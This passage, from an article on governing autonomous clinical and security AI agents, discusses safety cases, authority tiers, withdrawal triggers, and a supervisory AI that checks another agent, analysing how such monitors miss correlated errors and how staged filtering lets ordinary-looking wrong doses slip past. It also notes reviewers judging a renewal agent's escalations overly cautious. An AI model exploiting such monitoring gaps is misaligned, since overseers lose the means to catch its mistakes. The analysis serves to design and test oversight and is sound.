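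*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a four-tier scope of practice that a hospital might use to fill in the first document. Staff divide the work into tasks and assign each a tier based on its clinical risk, how easily someone can check the output, how urgent the task is and how much it relies on a physician's knowledge of the patient. They then look for anything that calls for closer review, such as irreversible harm, conflicting information or unfairness to some patients. Finally, they name who may act on the output and who must supervise. High-stakes decisions that nobody can easily check stay with physicians.

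The American Medical Association's framework of 13 October 2026 is less formal. It consists of four questions, which Kallur summarises:

- **Function:** what clinical task does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- **Evidence and risk:** what shows that it can do the task, and what happens if it fails?
- **Authority and oversight:** what may it do, under what conditions, and who oversees it?
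- **Accountability:** who is responsible for its risks and results?

The association recommends revisiting the second and third questions often. Under its framework, accountability depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November the association also adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective product injures a patient. The policy does not cover harm that results when a hospital connects a sound agent to an outdated drug list, because the product has no defect. In that case, the hospital had the control and the knowledge to prevent the harm.

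None of these documents sets a threshold that an agent must meet. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* criticizes existing frameworks for not defining how human oversight should change as autonomy grows, and the newer proposals still leave most of that to each hospital. Abu Dhabi's health regulator may go further. According to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026), it published a framework in October 2026 under which it would judge an AI system's competence separately for each clinical activity, and later standards would set the thresholds. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to test whether their scheme is practical and how it affects care.

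### Two short cases

The two cases below are illustrations, with all numbers invented. The first covers an agent that renews blood-pressure prescriptions for a group of clinics, and the second covers an agent that isolates office laptops in a hospital with no analyst on duty at night. Both agents would work at A3, so nobody would approve their individual actions.

| | Renewing blood-pressure drugs | Isolating office laptops |
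|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Patients suffer no more serious harm than when clinic staff renew these drugs | Isolating laptops at once does less harm than waiting for an analyst |
| Limits of use | Amlodipine, lisinopril and losartan at an unchanged dose, for adults who are not pregnant. Needs a blood pressure reading from the past three months and kidney and potassium tests from the past year. A clinician sees each patient yearly | Office laptops on the equipment list, between 20:00 and 08:00, when two independent sensors agree. At most five an hour |
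| Claim 1 and evidence | The agent cannot exceed its limits. Separate software blocked all 500 test requests that broke one | The agent cannot exceed its limits. Separate software blocked all 500 test commands against other machines |
| Claim 2 and evidence | The agent recognises patients who need a clinician. It caught 285 of 300 dangerous test cases, and clinic staff caught 276 | Enough isolations are right. In three months of silent running, 15 of the 60 laptops it would have isolated were under attack |
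| Claim 3 and evidence | The clinics would learn of any harm. They check hospital admissions monthly and telephone a sample of patients | The agent is fast enough. In 18 of 20 staged attacks, it isolated the laptop before the attack spread |
| Claim 4 and evidence | Staff can take over. In a drill, they cleared a day's requests by the next evening | Staff can undo a mistake. In a drill, the night team reconnected ten laptops within 15 minutes each |
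| Strongest doubt | The patient's health has changed, and the record does not show it | The equipment list is wrong about what a laptop does |
| Withdraw authority if | The agent misses five or more of the 40 dangerous cases that testers plant each month, or a renewal outside the limits reaches a pharmacy | The agent isolates anything but an office laptop, or fewer than one in ten isolations in three months stop a real attack |

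Both top claims are comparisons, because a claim that an agent is simply "safe" can't be tested. The renewal agent caught 95% of the dangerous cases and the staff caught 92%. With 300 cases, chance can move that difference by about four percentage points either way, so the agent could be anywhere from one point worse than the staff to seven points better. The clinics therefore have to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable. If they chose two points, the agent passes, but if they would accept no shortfall, they need to test more cases.

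The laptop agent meets its second claim even though three out of four isolations would have been mistakes. By the earlier calculation, isolating a laptop is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 5%. In the trial run, 25% of isolations would have been responses to real attacks, and the true figure probably lies between 16% and 37%. A renewal agent that was wrong three times out of four would be unacceptable, so a single pass mark for all AI agents would make little sense.

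The limits also determine which decisions people still make. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends putting human oversight before serious or irreversible actions instead of adding a nominal review at the end. In the two illustrations, clinicians still decide on dose changes and analysts still make the decisions about servers.

### The doubts that remain

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois who co-wrote a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on the Utah renewals, points out that people's health changes all the time and wants clinicians to stay involved. She also considers it dangerous to include drugs that need individual doses, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Requiring recent tests and a yearly visit partly addresses these concerns. But lisinopril can damage the kidneys of a dehydrated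 patient, and these checks won't identify someone on the drug who has been vomiting for three days and doesn't think to mention it. The agent can ask about recent illness, but some patients will click past the question. The clinics can't remove this risk, so somebody has to accept it openly or keep the agent at A2.

The 300 test cases cover only the dangers their writers thought of and only patients within the limits. Participants in the workshop behind PHTI's *Clinical AI* thought that developers might first test new tools on lower-risk patients but should extend them quickly to high-risk ones, who could benefit most. In a safety case, that extension is a new claim, because good results in people with uncomplicated high blood pressure do not show that the agent is safe for people with kidney disease.

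The strongest doubt about the laptop agent is that a ward may have borrowed an office laptop to display patients' readings without anyone updating the equipment list. The hospital can check this directly by visiting 50 randomly chosen laptops to see what they are being used for. A less obvious problem is that an attacker who knows the agent can isolate only five laptops an hour could provoke five isolations and then attack from a sixth laptop. The hospital could keep the limit but have the system telephone an analyst whenever the agent reaches it.

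### ADVOCATE and supervision by a second AI

The renewal agent in the illustration misses 5% of dangerous cases. A second AI could check its work for far less than a physician would cost. The most ambitious attempt at this is ADVOCATE, a programme funded by ARPA-H to develop agents that care for people with heart failure between visits. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page describes agents that adjust medicines, appointments, diet and exercise by themselves, which is A4. It also acknowledges that there is currently no clear way to ensure that clinical agents work safely at scale, and proposes a supervisory AI, or "overseer", as part of the answer.

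ARPA-H has chosen six teams:

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent built around a clinical decision engine |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent that extends its existing health app, Olivia |
| Updoc | Patient-facing agent whose every proposed action must pass rules that clinicians wrote |
| Stanford University | Supervisory AI for the patient-facing agents, designed to work for any disease |
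| Duke University | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Silent running and randomised trials, then use across 21 medical centres |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the results. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, out of $62.7 million over four years, although Atman Health (2026) gives the programme's length as 39 months.

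The three developers of patient-facing agents must submit a package for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. Atman announced its award on 9 September 2026, so its deadline should fall around September 2028. It plans to begin formal discussions with FDA in the first year, and its route to authorisation includes an investigational device exemption, which lets a company test an unauthorised device on patients. Unlike the Utah pilots, ADVOCATE is seeking the agency's approval. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, ARPA-H hopes to set a precedent for generative AI in high-risk care.

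TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* reports that ARPA-H's programme manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants the agents to be able to do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone, and that the agency expects this to eventually include new prescriptions and diagnoses. The case for trying is strong, because nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist. Atman cites patient registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three of the four recommended types of drug. But its chief medical officer, Rahul Deo, says that a single wrong adjustment can put a heart failure patient in the emergency department.

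Atman and UpDoc both try to limit what the language model can decide. At Atman, the model reads records and talks to patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 fixed criteria makes the clinical decisions. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in 2025, that gives insulin doses within limits set by clinicians. Fixed rules are easier to inspect because they give the same answer every time, but a faulty rule will fail the same kind of patient every time. Atman's engine also can't correct a kidney result that the language model misread.

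### When the supervisor misses the same cases

The benefit of a supervisor depends on which cases it misses. The share of dangerous cases that get past both systems is

both miss = a × m

where a is the share that the first agent misses, and m is the share of *those* cases that the supervisor misses too. Suppose the first agent misses 5% of dangerous cases and the supervisor, tested alone, misses 10%. If their errors are independent, m is also 10%, and both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. If the supervisor misses half of what the first agent missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, five times as many. For 1,000 dangerous cases:

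| | First agent misses | Supervisor misses when tested alone | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Supervisor misses half of the first agent's misses | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Weaker supervisor, independent errors | 50 | 200 | 10 |

Testing the supervisor alone cannot distinguish the first two rows, because it misses 100 cases in both. In the second row, the first agent also missed 25 of those cases. The supervisor in the third row misses twice as many cases as the one in the second when tested alone, but lets fewer than half as many through in practice. A hospital that chose between these two by stand-alone accuracy would pick the one that lets more missed cases through. The overlap in the second row corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two systems' errors, so it can occur even when the systems are not near copies of each other.

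Measuring m takes many cases that the first agent has already missed. The illustrative test of 300 dangerous cases produced only 15 such misses. If the supervisor also missed three of those 15, m could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, a range too wide to distinguish an excellent supervisor from a poor one. Collecting 100 misses would take about 2,000 dangerous cases. Until a developer has collected enough misses to measure m, a safety case should not multiply the two miss rates.

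Agents that share a model or a record are likely to make the same errors, like the teams of agents that all read the same misleading note. A supervisor that runs on a different model and requests test results directly from the laboratory is more likely to notice a mistake in the chart.

Stanford's supervisor will use three stages: a filter for unusual cases, a check against rules, and an agent that researches individual claims and gives its reasons. Each stage needs more computing power than the last, so filtering cases in this order should keep costs down. But if each stage passes on only the cases that look suspicious, a wrong dose that looks ordinary, such as a standard dose given to someone whose kidneys are failing, will never reach the third. Sending a random sample of cases straight to the third stage would show how often this happens.

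A supervisor also raises false alarms. Suppose the first agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them on dangerous cases, and misses five of those cases. If the supervisor wrongly questions 2% of the other 9,900 decisions, clinicians get 198 needless queries. The supervisor catches an average of 4.5 of the five missed cases if its errors are independent of the first agent's, or 2.5 if it misses half of them. Clinicians therefore get about 44 needless queries per catch if errors are independent, and 79 if the supervisor misses half.

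The formula also applies to human supervisors. A physician who sees the agent's answer first may share its mistakes, as the CORA experiment showed. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which fewer than half of human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone.

### Withdrawing authority

The two illustrative cases need different ways of detecting the agent's mistakes. When the agent isolates a harmless laptop, the laptop's owner calls within hours of starting work, so the live record soon shows how often the agent is wrong. The clinics may not hear about harm from a wrong renewal, so the renewal case relies on planted test cases.

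The trigger of five misses in 40 is a compromise between detecting a decline quickly and avoiding false alarms. An agent that still misses 5% of dangerous cases will reach it by chance in about one month in 20. If the miss rate has tripled to 15%, the chance of detecting this is 74% in the first month and 93% within two. A trigger of four misses would raise the first-month chance to 87%, but false alarms would come about one month in seven. Because some alarms will be false, the first response should be mild. The agent goes back to A2, and clinicians approve each renewal while somebody investigates. The software should make it impossible for a renewal to break a fixed limit, so a single renewal that does so is enough to suspend the agent.

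Suspending an agent can hurt patients. If the renewal agent handles 40 requests a day and nobody takes over the queue, people will run out of tablets. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* therefore proposes that withdrawal include a clinical handover, so that somebody takes responsibility for everything the agent left unfinished. For the renewal agent, that might include a potassium test it had asked a patient to get next week. The laptop agent leaves less unfinished, but someone still needs a list of the machines it has isolated.

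The same paper warns that a series of reasonable actions can gradually leave fewer ways to correct a mistake. Four 90-day renewals may each be sensible, yet together they can leave a patient unexamined for a year. The paper proposes that the agent's authority expire unless someone renews it, and that it shrink as fewer ways to correct mistakes remain. Whether this improves safety beyond ordinary safeguards is an open question.

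Commercial advice tends to focus on increasing agents' authority. GitLab's *Earn autonomy with evidence*, which is about software agents, sensibly recommends an explicit threshold for each increase in autonomy and warns that a human check nobody really performs is worse than none. But it also recommends that once a step meets its threshold, regular reviewers should ask why autonomy hasn't widened. In a clinic, that would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to be careful, which is how the Nimrod's safety case went wrong.

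### Who writes, challenges, approves and reopens the case

The organisation that uses the agent should write the safety case, because the limits, the laboratory link and the takeover plan are its own. The vendor supplies test results and must disclose known failures. The security team can write most of the case for the laptop agent, but somebody from the wards should check the equipment list.

The writers will usually want the project to succeed, so the challenger should be someone who gains nothing from it. The challenger needs access to the logs and enough money to run their own tests, perhaps on 50 dangerous cases that the writers have never seen. A named executive then approves the safety case and accepts the remaining risks. This would be the medical director for renewals and the head of security for laptops. The head of security would also need the medical director's agreement, because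 wrongly isolating a laptop would disrupt the wards.

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. A pharmacist, nurse or night technician who sees one of the withdrawal conditions should be able to suspend the agent at once, but only the executive who approved the safety case should be able to restore its authority. The AMA's August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, similarly calls for physicians to help define where human oversight remains essential and to intervene when technology fails a patient.

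*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, developers or other specialists look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces laws and contracts. At A3, oversight has to rely much more on the systemic layer, and a hospital that removes approval without giving someone time for the monthly tests has reduced its oversight. The paper also warns about an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An executive who signs the safety case but cannot get the logs from the vendor is in that position.

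Incidents, near misses and updates should each lead back to a particular part of the case:

| What happens | What to reopen | The agent in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist stops a lisinopril renewal for a patient who has become pregnant | Claim 2, and how the agent asks about pregnancy | A2 for all patients who could be pregnant |
| The vendor replaces the language model | Claim 2, with the old test cases and some new ones | The old model stays, or the agent drops to A2 |
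| The agent isolates a laptop that displays patients' readings | Claim 1 and the equipment list | Suspended until staff have checked the list |
| An attack spreads from a laptop before the agent acts | Claim 3, with that attack added to the staged tests | Keeps its authority, since waiting for an analyst would be slower |

The pharmacist's catch is a near miss, because nobody came to harm. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they reveal a fault sooner if people report them. A sudden rise in reports may only mean that staff have started to take reporting seriously, and managers should not respond by discouraging it.

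Reopening one claim takes much less work than repeating everything. If separate software enforces the limits, a new language model does not affect claim 1, and the takeover drill remains valid. Changes that look harmless should also reopen the claims they affect. After reviewers judged some of the Utah software's escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could also let dangerous cases through more often, so the company should run the dangerous test cases on the new version first.

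### What a small hospital or firm could afford

Most of the work in a safety case is the same whether the agent handles 2,000 renewals a year or 200,000. In the illustration, suppose writing one test case takes 15 minutes and two clinicians spend five minutes each judging it. The first 300 cases then take 125 hours, and 40 a month take another 200 hours a year. If an agent saves three minutes of a clinician's time per renewal, it must handle 6,500 renewals in the first year to save the 325 hours spent on checking. A small clinic with 2,000 renewals would save 100 hours and still spend 325 on checking.

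In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published recommendations for clinical AI that leave most of this work to individual facilities. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, says that only some hospitals can afford to evaluate AI themselves. He and his colleagues want changes that would ease the burden on small hospital systems.

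Clinics could reduce this work by sharing it. If 20 clinics used the same test cases, the 325 hours would come to about 16 each. Duke's part of ADVOCATE will test agents on both Epic's and Oracle's records systems, and Kaiser intends to produce reusable deployment plans, so a rural hospital might be able to reuse work from both. But Cohen also points out that medical AI's performance depends heavily on how a hospital implements it. Each clinic would still have to confirm that the agent finds the latest kidney test in its own records and that someone takes over when the agent stops. A clinic that cannot make these checks can keep the agent at A2 and accept that it will save less time.

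A small firm with 40 laptops and no night shift might not see a single real attack in three months of silent running, so it could not confirm the second claim on its own. It can ask its security provider how many isolations across all its customers turned out to be justified, and what happened when they were not. The local part of the case takes little work, because the list of equipment the agent may isolate fits on one page and a wrong isolation loses one person a morning's work. The firm should keep its servers and payment terminals off that list, and spend an afternoon practising how to isolate a laptop and bring it back into use.
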